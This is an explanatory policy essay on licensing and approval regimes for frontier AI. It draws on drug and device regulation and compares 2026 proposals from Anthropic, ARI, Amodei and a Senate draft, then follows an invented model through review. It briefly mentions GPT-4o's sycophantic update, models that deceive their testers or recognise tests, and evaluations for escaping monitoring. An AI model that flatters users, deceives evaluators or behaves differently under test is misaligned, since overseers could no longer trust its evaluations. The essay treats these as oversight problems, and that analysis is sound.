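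In another 2025 study, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues looked for recalls among 950 AI devices. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, but this does not prove that trials would have prevented them, because companies may test different kinds of device to different degrees. Recalls are often just software updates, and many faults harm nobody. The early timing is stronger evidence that trials would help, since a realistic trial would have had some chance of catching a fault that users notice within months.

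The FDA has a promising answer to the problem that AI products keep changing. Under a law passed in 2022, a company can ask for approval of a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

- The company describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
- It sets out how it will develop and test each change, including the results that the new version must achieve.
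- It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control the risks.

If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change normally goes back to the agency.

A developer of a general-purpose model could use such a plan for updates to its refusal training, with a rule that no update may lower the model's scores on agreed safety tests. The plan would not work for a new generation of model, because nobody can list in advance what that model will be able to do. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users falls between these cases, because it looked like a routine improvement and would have passed under any plan that lacked a test for flattery.

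### Approval, testing and liability in theory

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles examine how to regulate developers whose algorithms may harm other people to an uncertain degree. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society, but that testing combined with developer liability comes close if tests are cheap.

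An invented example, much simpler than their model, illustrates the idea. Suppose a developer can build a cautious model that earns 10 units and harms nobody, or an ambitious one that earns 12 but has a 1% chance of doing 500 units of harm to other people. Suppose also that the developer's earnings equal the benefit to society before subtracting any harm. The ambitious model does an expected 5 units of harm, so its expected net benefit is 7, compared with 10 for the cautious model.

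A regulator who asks only whether benefits exceed expected harm will approve either model, so the developer builds the ambitious one. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the cautious model, because it would expect to keep 10 from that model and 7 from the ambitious one. But if it would go bankrupt after paying 100, its expected payment is only 1, and it again prefers the ambitious model.

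Suppose a test could reveal for certain whether the ambitious model is harmful. With no liability, the developer could ignore a bad result and still earn its 12. If it stood to lose 100, it would keep the harmful model off the market. The ambitious model would then earn 12 in 99% of cases and harm nobody, for an average of 11.88. As long as the test costs less than 1.88, building and testing the ambitious model is better than building the cautious one.

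A regulator who saw the same test result could also refuse to approve the harmful model. Liability adds most when some risk remains after testing, because it gives the developer a reason to reduce risks that a regulator would tolerate. It adds little if victims cannot trace their loss to a particular model, or if a model deceives its testers and then does more damage than the developer can pay for.

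Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani consider timing in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022). In their model, a company first pays for experiments and then decides whether to launch. People go on learning about the product while it is in use, and enough bad news leads to its withdrawal. Henry and his co-authors compare prior authorisation, withdrawal and liability:

- Where an activity brings large benefits to other people, the law should shield companies from liability. A company that pays for every harm but collects only part of the benefit will abandon some valuable products.
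- Where those wider benefits are small, liability is useful because it discourages companies from pursuing products that are not worth the risk.
- Where a regulator does require prior authorisation, it should be fairly lenient, since it can withdraw the product if the news is bad.

Guerreiro and his co-authors are more favourable to liability, largely because they focus on harm to others, while Henry and his co-authors also consider benefits to others that the company cannot charge for. The better guide depends on the product. A model that helps hospitals repair their networks has wide benefits of this kind, but a more addictive companion chatbot probably has none.

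The case for lenient authorisation depends on being able to learn from use and then withdraw the product. It therefore suits a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers and whose likely harms are common and fairly mild. The same reasoning favours a strict decision before release for a downloadable model, because it can't be reliably withdrawn, and for any model whose first serious failure might be a pandemic.

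### Who is able to review a frontier model?

A regulator needs staff who understand the product, but AI companies employ most of the people who do. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, so academics and officials have had little chance to learn by building such models.

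Close supervision can take many people. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the United States had over 60,000 government bank examiners in 2022. By comparison, METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six people each.

A shortage of expertise makes regulatory capture more likely, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture seldom requires bribery. Officials may depend on companies to explain the technology, or hope to work for them later. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced the careers of FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. This doesn't show that they had been lenient, since a company might prefer to hire a reviewer known for being demanding. But officials who antagonize companies risk hurting their job prospects, especially in AI,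 where there are only a handful of leading employers.

Some of the best evidence on how to keep reviewers honest comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, with 473 factories that had to submit pollution audits. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their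 pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. Even so, the old Gujarat system closely resembles current practice in AI, where developers often choose and pay the people who check their work. Paying evaluators from a common fund would cost little. Random assignment would be harder because so few organisations can do the work, and some specialise in one kind of risk.

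A two-year ban on joining an AI company after leaving the regulator would weaken the incentive to please future employers, but it would also worsen the staff shortage by putting off many of the engineers the regulator wants to hire. Higher pay would help with both problems, though no government is likely to match what a frontier developer offers. Congress could set an industry levy by law, without negotiating it with the companies that pay it, and spend part of it on computing power and model access for university researchers. That would slowly produce evaluators who have never worked for a developer.

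## What would an approval regime for advanced AI look like?

Legislators designing an approval regime for AI have to decide which models need approval, at what stage, and what happens if the regulator is slow or mistaken. Most of the detailed proposals date from 2026. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stricter rules on 30 November. Three senators were negotiating a bill in September, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has drafted a blueprint for federal law. A 2024 proposal follows the FAA's aircraft certification process almost step by step.

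The FDA gained the power to refuse drugs gradually. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with regulators learning what to test from lighter rules on reporting and registration before they get a veto. They see two main obstacles to starting with a veto. A regulator would struggle to enforce rigorous testing, and nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They also acknowledge that going slowly has a drawback. The country recovered from the drug disasters that helped push Congress to act, but it might not recover from the first AI catastrophe.

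### Which models need permission?

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it. According to Carpenter and Ezell, computing providers may also be able to detect large runs, which would make them hard to hide.

Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs. A company with a $2 billion research budget that trains its largest model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under only Anthropic's rule. ARI's rule alone would cover a start-up that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spends $200 million on training and has little revenue.

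Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so according to both proposals, regulators will eventually need a trigger based on capability. Such a trigger would be closer to what people are worried about, but a regulator can measure a model's abilities only once it exists, and by then the developer may be using it. It would make sense to use computing power to determine who must notify the regulator, and capability tests to determine how demanding the review is.

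Regulators also have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Anthropic would require a new system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for the general release of a model that is materially more capable in a covered area of risk than any the developer has deployed before. It would also require one for the release of a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model had. An approval law could use the same two conditions.

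Those conditions would not cover changes that customers make. A business that builds on someone else's model may give it new tools or set up its own monitoring, either of which can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such businesses often lack the expertise and inside information to test the resulting system. A regulator might therefore have to approve the developer's model and, separately, a few of the riskiest uses.

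### Before training, internal use or release?

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some training runs should need approval too, because a trained model can do harm if thieves steal it before its release, while an unapproved drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone.

Under the aircraft-style proposal, a developer planning a training run above the threshold must first apply for authorisation. It submits a description of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities will progress, and its safety and security measures. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on requirements for deployment and on experiments to test each one. The developer then carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results before issuing a document that sets the conditions of use.

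Nobody can test a model before it exists, so requiring approval before training would mostly control security and planning. It would do little to identify a dangerous model, but it would give the regulator time to prepare for one.

Internal deployment is harder to leave out, because requiring approval only before public release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's June framework concentrates on deployment, but its six-monthly risk reports would also cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. ARI counts internal use as deployment throughout. It also wants developers to tell the government every quarter how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report important changes within four business days.

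In his November essay, Amodei lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Under the proposal, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), companies would complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Under the fifth principle, authorities could stop the training or use of extremely capable models that fell short of safety standards, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

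#### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety and alignment testing would get narrow exemptions. Anthropic has started with its own 14-day version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

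Some simple algebra supports the comparison. Suppose research on the next model proceeds at speed a with the old model's help and at speed b with the new one's. During a wait of w months, researchers do a × w units of work, which would have taken them only a × w / b months with the new model. The wait therefore costs

w × (1 − a/b)

months. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a three-month wait delays the next model by about eight days. If it makes research four times as fast, the same wait costs two and a quarter months. The rule hardly affects ordinary progress and slows developers most when each model greatly accelerates work on the next.

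Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the medians of very wide distributions. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, so the real delay would probably be shorter. Amodei's version applies only to "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer could adopt a series of modest upgrades internally without waiting. Lifland would prefer a longer wait, along with caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

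### What must a developer show, and who checks?

Anthropic would make developers test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The developer publishes a summary of the results, and at least one independent evaluator reviews its risk report. The framework then offers legislators several ways to stop a dangerous model. In one, an agency could seek fines, forbid the developer to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. It could do so only after a listed violation:

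- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

An optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. That would protect developers from officials with a political grudge, a reasonable concern after the June directive against Anthropic. But if government scientists found a reliable way around a model's safeguards a week after the developer and the evaluator had both judged it safe, the agency could do nothing unless one of them changed its mind.

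Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework, takes the FAA as its model. The framework is less strict than that model, because it requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly" but does not make them wait for a review before each release.

Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator would write minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, which California's SB 53 does not do. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but only the government could judge whether a framework is good enough.

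ARI would also never let the margin of safety fall below its level in the previous review cycle. This would stop developers from weakening their commitments when competition gets tougher, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Technical requirements could still relax as safety science improves, provided the margin stayed the same. But there is no agreed unit for measuring that margin, so the regulator and the developer might never agree on whether a new method preserves it.

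Anthropic's grounds for blocking a model and ARI's standards both concern only risk. The AI Now Institute draws the lesson from the FDA that a regulator should demand evidence of benefit as well as safety, but this idea has had little influence on Anthropic's or ARI's criteria.

The proposals differ more on who should do the testing. ARI would start with government examiners, including a team that supervises each developer as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. If enough competent private firms emerge, each developer would choose one to examine it alongside the government. Later, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and hopes a government agency can supplement or replace them. It suggests paying the evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases,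 much as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors.

ARI's order makes it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient examiner. But ARI expects the government to run short of capacity rather than competence, which seems optimistic because expertise is scarce outside the companies.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's framework with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment. OpenAI's version would be easier to start because an evaluator's mistake could not hold up a product, but a developer could also ignore the evaluator's valid objections.

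### Deadlines, appeals and withdrawal

Of these three proposals, only the aircraft-style one is an approval regime in the strict sense, because a model cannot be deployed until the regulator finishes its review. Under Anthropic's framework and ARI's blueprint, a developer that meets its obligations may deploy a model unless officials act to stop it.

ARI relies on emergency orders for dangers that its standards do not cover. Senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the case, unless the court took too long. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. Under this rule, the government would have had to take its June directive against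 Anthropic to court within three days or let it lapse.

ARI is stricter about ordinary disagreements. If a developer and the regulator dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks the developer should halt until they settle it. But a regulator who could stop a model by disputing its safeguards would seldom need the emergency power, since an emergency order expires in three days.

*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who led the Senate talks, had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. They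 had published no text by 14 September. On 30 November, Amodei was still writing about a federal bill as a future possibility.

| Proposal | Trigger | What officials could stop | Who tests | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-style design, 2024 | Planned training computation | Training and deployment | The developer, with the regulator checking | The developer must wait |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus high revenue or research spending | Later deployments; in extreme cases, current use | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer may deploy |
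| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier models | Training, internal use and release | Government agencies or licensed private bodies | The waiting period ends after 60 to 90 days |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The most advanced capabilities | Release | Under negotiation | Under negotiation |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Development, internal use and release | The government, later with private firms | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours |

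### Alternatives to approving each model

A government could supervise companies instead of judging their models one at a time. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American bank regulators collect hundreds or thousands of indicators about each large bank every quarter. They do not approve every loan. An AI supervisor with similar access could notice that a developer had cut its safety staff or was using an untested model internally, and it would not have to decide when an update becomes a new model. However, a company that follows its own procedures can still release a bad product, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

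Amodei's June essay also allows for "regulatory markets", in which the government authorises and inspects private organisations that evaluate models. These organisations could pay engineers more than a government agency can, and might compete to develop better tests. But they might also compete for customers by being lenient, and the government can prevent that only if its own staff can recognise a poor evaluation. ARI therefore wants federal examiners to keep doing some of the examinations permanently.

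Another possibility is to let developers decide for themselves whether to deploy, make them publish their evidence, and let courts hold them liable for harm. This doesn't delay deployment or require officials to predict the future, but it does little about the worst harms. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. He writes, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Congress would have to make that explicit, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's approval of high-risk medical devices blocks many injury claims under state law.

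Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A serious argument for a ban is that an approval regime is useful only if reviewers can tell safe models from dangerous ones, and they may be unable to do that for a system far more capable than they are. But legislators would have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, and a developer might cross the legal threshold through a series of ordinary improvements. Amodei rejects even a pause, because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits are too great to forgo.

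Lifland's group takes a position between these. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, a regulator should decide separately whether a developer may release a model for download, and should require a higher standard of proof than for access through the developer's servers. Approval of the hosted version would be poor evidence that the downloadable one is safe. Many of the safeguards, such as programs that screen requests, run on the developer's servers, and people who download the model can train away its refusals.

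Foreign developers don't need American permission. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, refusing to approve an American model would give some months to prepare for a Chinese equivalent. That time would help with newly discovered software flaws, but much less if nobody knows how to control such a model. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he considers international agreement necessary.

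Carpenter and Ezell also expect common minimum standards to matter more for AI than for medicines, since the harm can spread across borders and developers might move to lenient countries. Drug regulation gives some reason for hope, because European countries once had weaker approval rules than the United States and moved towards the American standard without weakening it. That took decades, though, and Europeans had their own patients to protect. A government that expects to profit from a new AI industry may feel less pressure to adopt stricter rules.

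### Would the largest companies gain?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let the biggest developers write the rules and shut out everyone else, because only the biggest can afford the lawyers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI at length but never how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch.

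Small companies would be exempt from most of these rules, since the thresholds start at hundreds of millions of dollars. The burden would fall on companies just becoming large enough to compete. Under Anthropic's version, a developer that used enough computing power and increased its revenue from $490 million to $510 million would suddenly need evaluators, risk reports and a security programme that its older rivals had built over years. A regulator could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties and paying for some of the tests. Legislators should still be wary when a company proposes the threshold for its own industry.

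Le Pogam's second complaint is partly unfair, because Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, and Anthropic's framework includes court review. But those measures guard less against friendly officials who trust the company too much, as the FAA did with Boeing, than against hostile ones.

### Is a licence a restraint on speech?

American courts are extremely suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws that require official permission before someone can speak or publish. A developer could argue that a model is information, so publishing it is speech.

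Encryption provides the closest precedent. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the larger group never ruled. In 2001, another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, regardless of what the code expressed.

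A similar argument could justify licensing a model because it can break into computer networks. Model weights also convey much less to a human reader than Bernstein's code did. A rule about harmful manipulation, one of the dangers on ARI's list, would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, since a court might see it as regulating what a model says. Courts would almost certainly strike down a Chinese-style test of political content. Limits on training and internal use seem legally safer, because the developer is not publishing anything. The constitutional argument against licensing is probably strongest for open-weight models, which are also the models a regulator most needs to stop before release.

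In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor carried the burden of proof, acted within a short fixed period and obtained a prompt court decision. ARI's 72-hour orders would come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The aircraft-style design would not, because the developer carries the burden of proof and has to wait if the regulator is late. Those two features help make drug approval effective, but they would be the hardest to keep if courts treated models like films.

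### Could a federal law weaken state rules?

The Senate draft would override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption, so companies would face one set of rules instead of fifty. But if the federal power to block models turned out to be weak, the public could lose more than it gained. California, for example, might lose its reports on internal deployment. In September, nobody could tell whether the exchange was a good one, because there was no agreement on how much power the federal government would get.

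Anthropic would accept federal pre-emption of state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the specific functions that the law covers. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed. Similarly, ARI proposes that developers that comply with the federal rules would automatically satisfy any state rule that is no stricter. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

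Supporters of a federal floor, which would let states add their own requirements, tend to overlook that one state could delay a model's release across the whole country. If California required its own approval, a developer would have trouble releasing a model everywhere else while keeping it out of California. The delay would be worthwhile only if the federal reviewer had been careless. Mowshowitz would let Congress override the states on matters such as content labelling and deepfakes, but hardly at all on frontier models.

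### One model from application to withdrawal

Suppose Congress adopts a strict combination of these proposals, and a developer wants to build a model called Heron. Everything about Heron is invented.

1. In January, the developer applies to train Heron with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The regulator can check that figure against the data centre's records. The application also contains a forecast of Heron's abilities. No accepted method exists for predicting which dangerous abilities a training run will produce.
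2. In February, inspectors try to break into the developer's network and find two weaknesses. Once the developer has fixed them, the regulator authorises training. Attempted break-ins are a standard way to find flaws, but no accepted test shows that a company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.
3. In May, halfway through training, evaluators examine a saved copy. It already finds software flaws better than the developer had forecast for the finished model, so the regulator pauses the run for two weeks while the developer improves its monitoring. Evaluators can measure this skill. They have no accepted score at which training should stop.
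4. In August, the developer asks to use the finished model internally. Evaluators whom the regulator has assigned look for deception and attempts to escape monitoring, and find none. No accepted test distinguishes a trustworthy model from one that has recognised the test. The regulator permits use on an isolated network only.
5. The regulator also bars Heron from helping to build its successor for 90 days. The developer objects that Heron is not significantly more capable than its last model. There is no accepted measure that would settle the argument, so the regulator relies on its own judgement.
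6. In November, the developer applies for public release. In one trial, biologists attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, half of them with Heron's help. In another, hospital staff use Heron to repair their networks and work 30% faster. Both trials use ordinary experimental methods. Nobody has an accepted way to turn the first result into the probability of an attack, or to weigh that probability against the benefit to hospitals.
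7. The law gives the regulator 60 days. In January it approves access through the developer's servers and refuses publication for download, with written reasons for both decisions. The developer appeals against the refusal. The court can check whether the regulator followed the law and had evidence, but the judges have no better test of Heron's safety, and they uphold the decision.
8. The developer releases Heron to 30,000 closely followed users, then to 300,000, and then to everyone. Counting cases works well at this stage for harms that are quick and easy to recognise. It cannot exclude slow harms or a rare catastrophe.
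9. In October, criminals use Heron to break into a hospital chain. The regulator issues an emergency order, the developer switches Heron off the same day, and a court extends the order before the 72 hours run out. Other hospitals lose a tool that was protecting them, and no accepted method exists for deciding whether the shutdown makes hospitals safer overall.
10. The developer retrains Heron and shows that the criminals' method no longer works. It cannot show that similar methods would fail too, because no accepted test covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. The regulator withdraws its approval. The developer still has the weights, so inspectors go on checking the servers where it keeps them.
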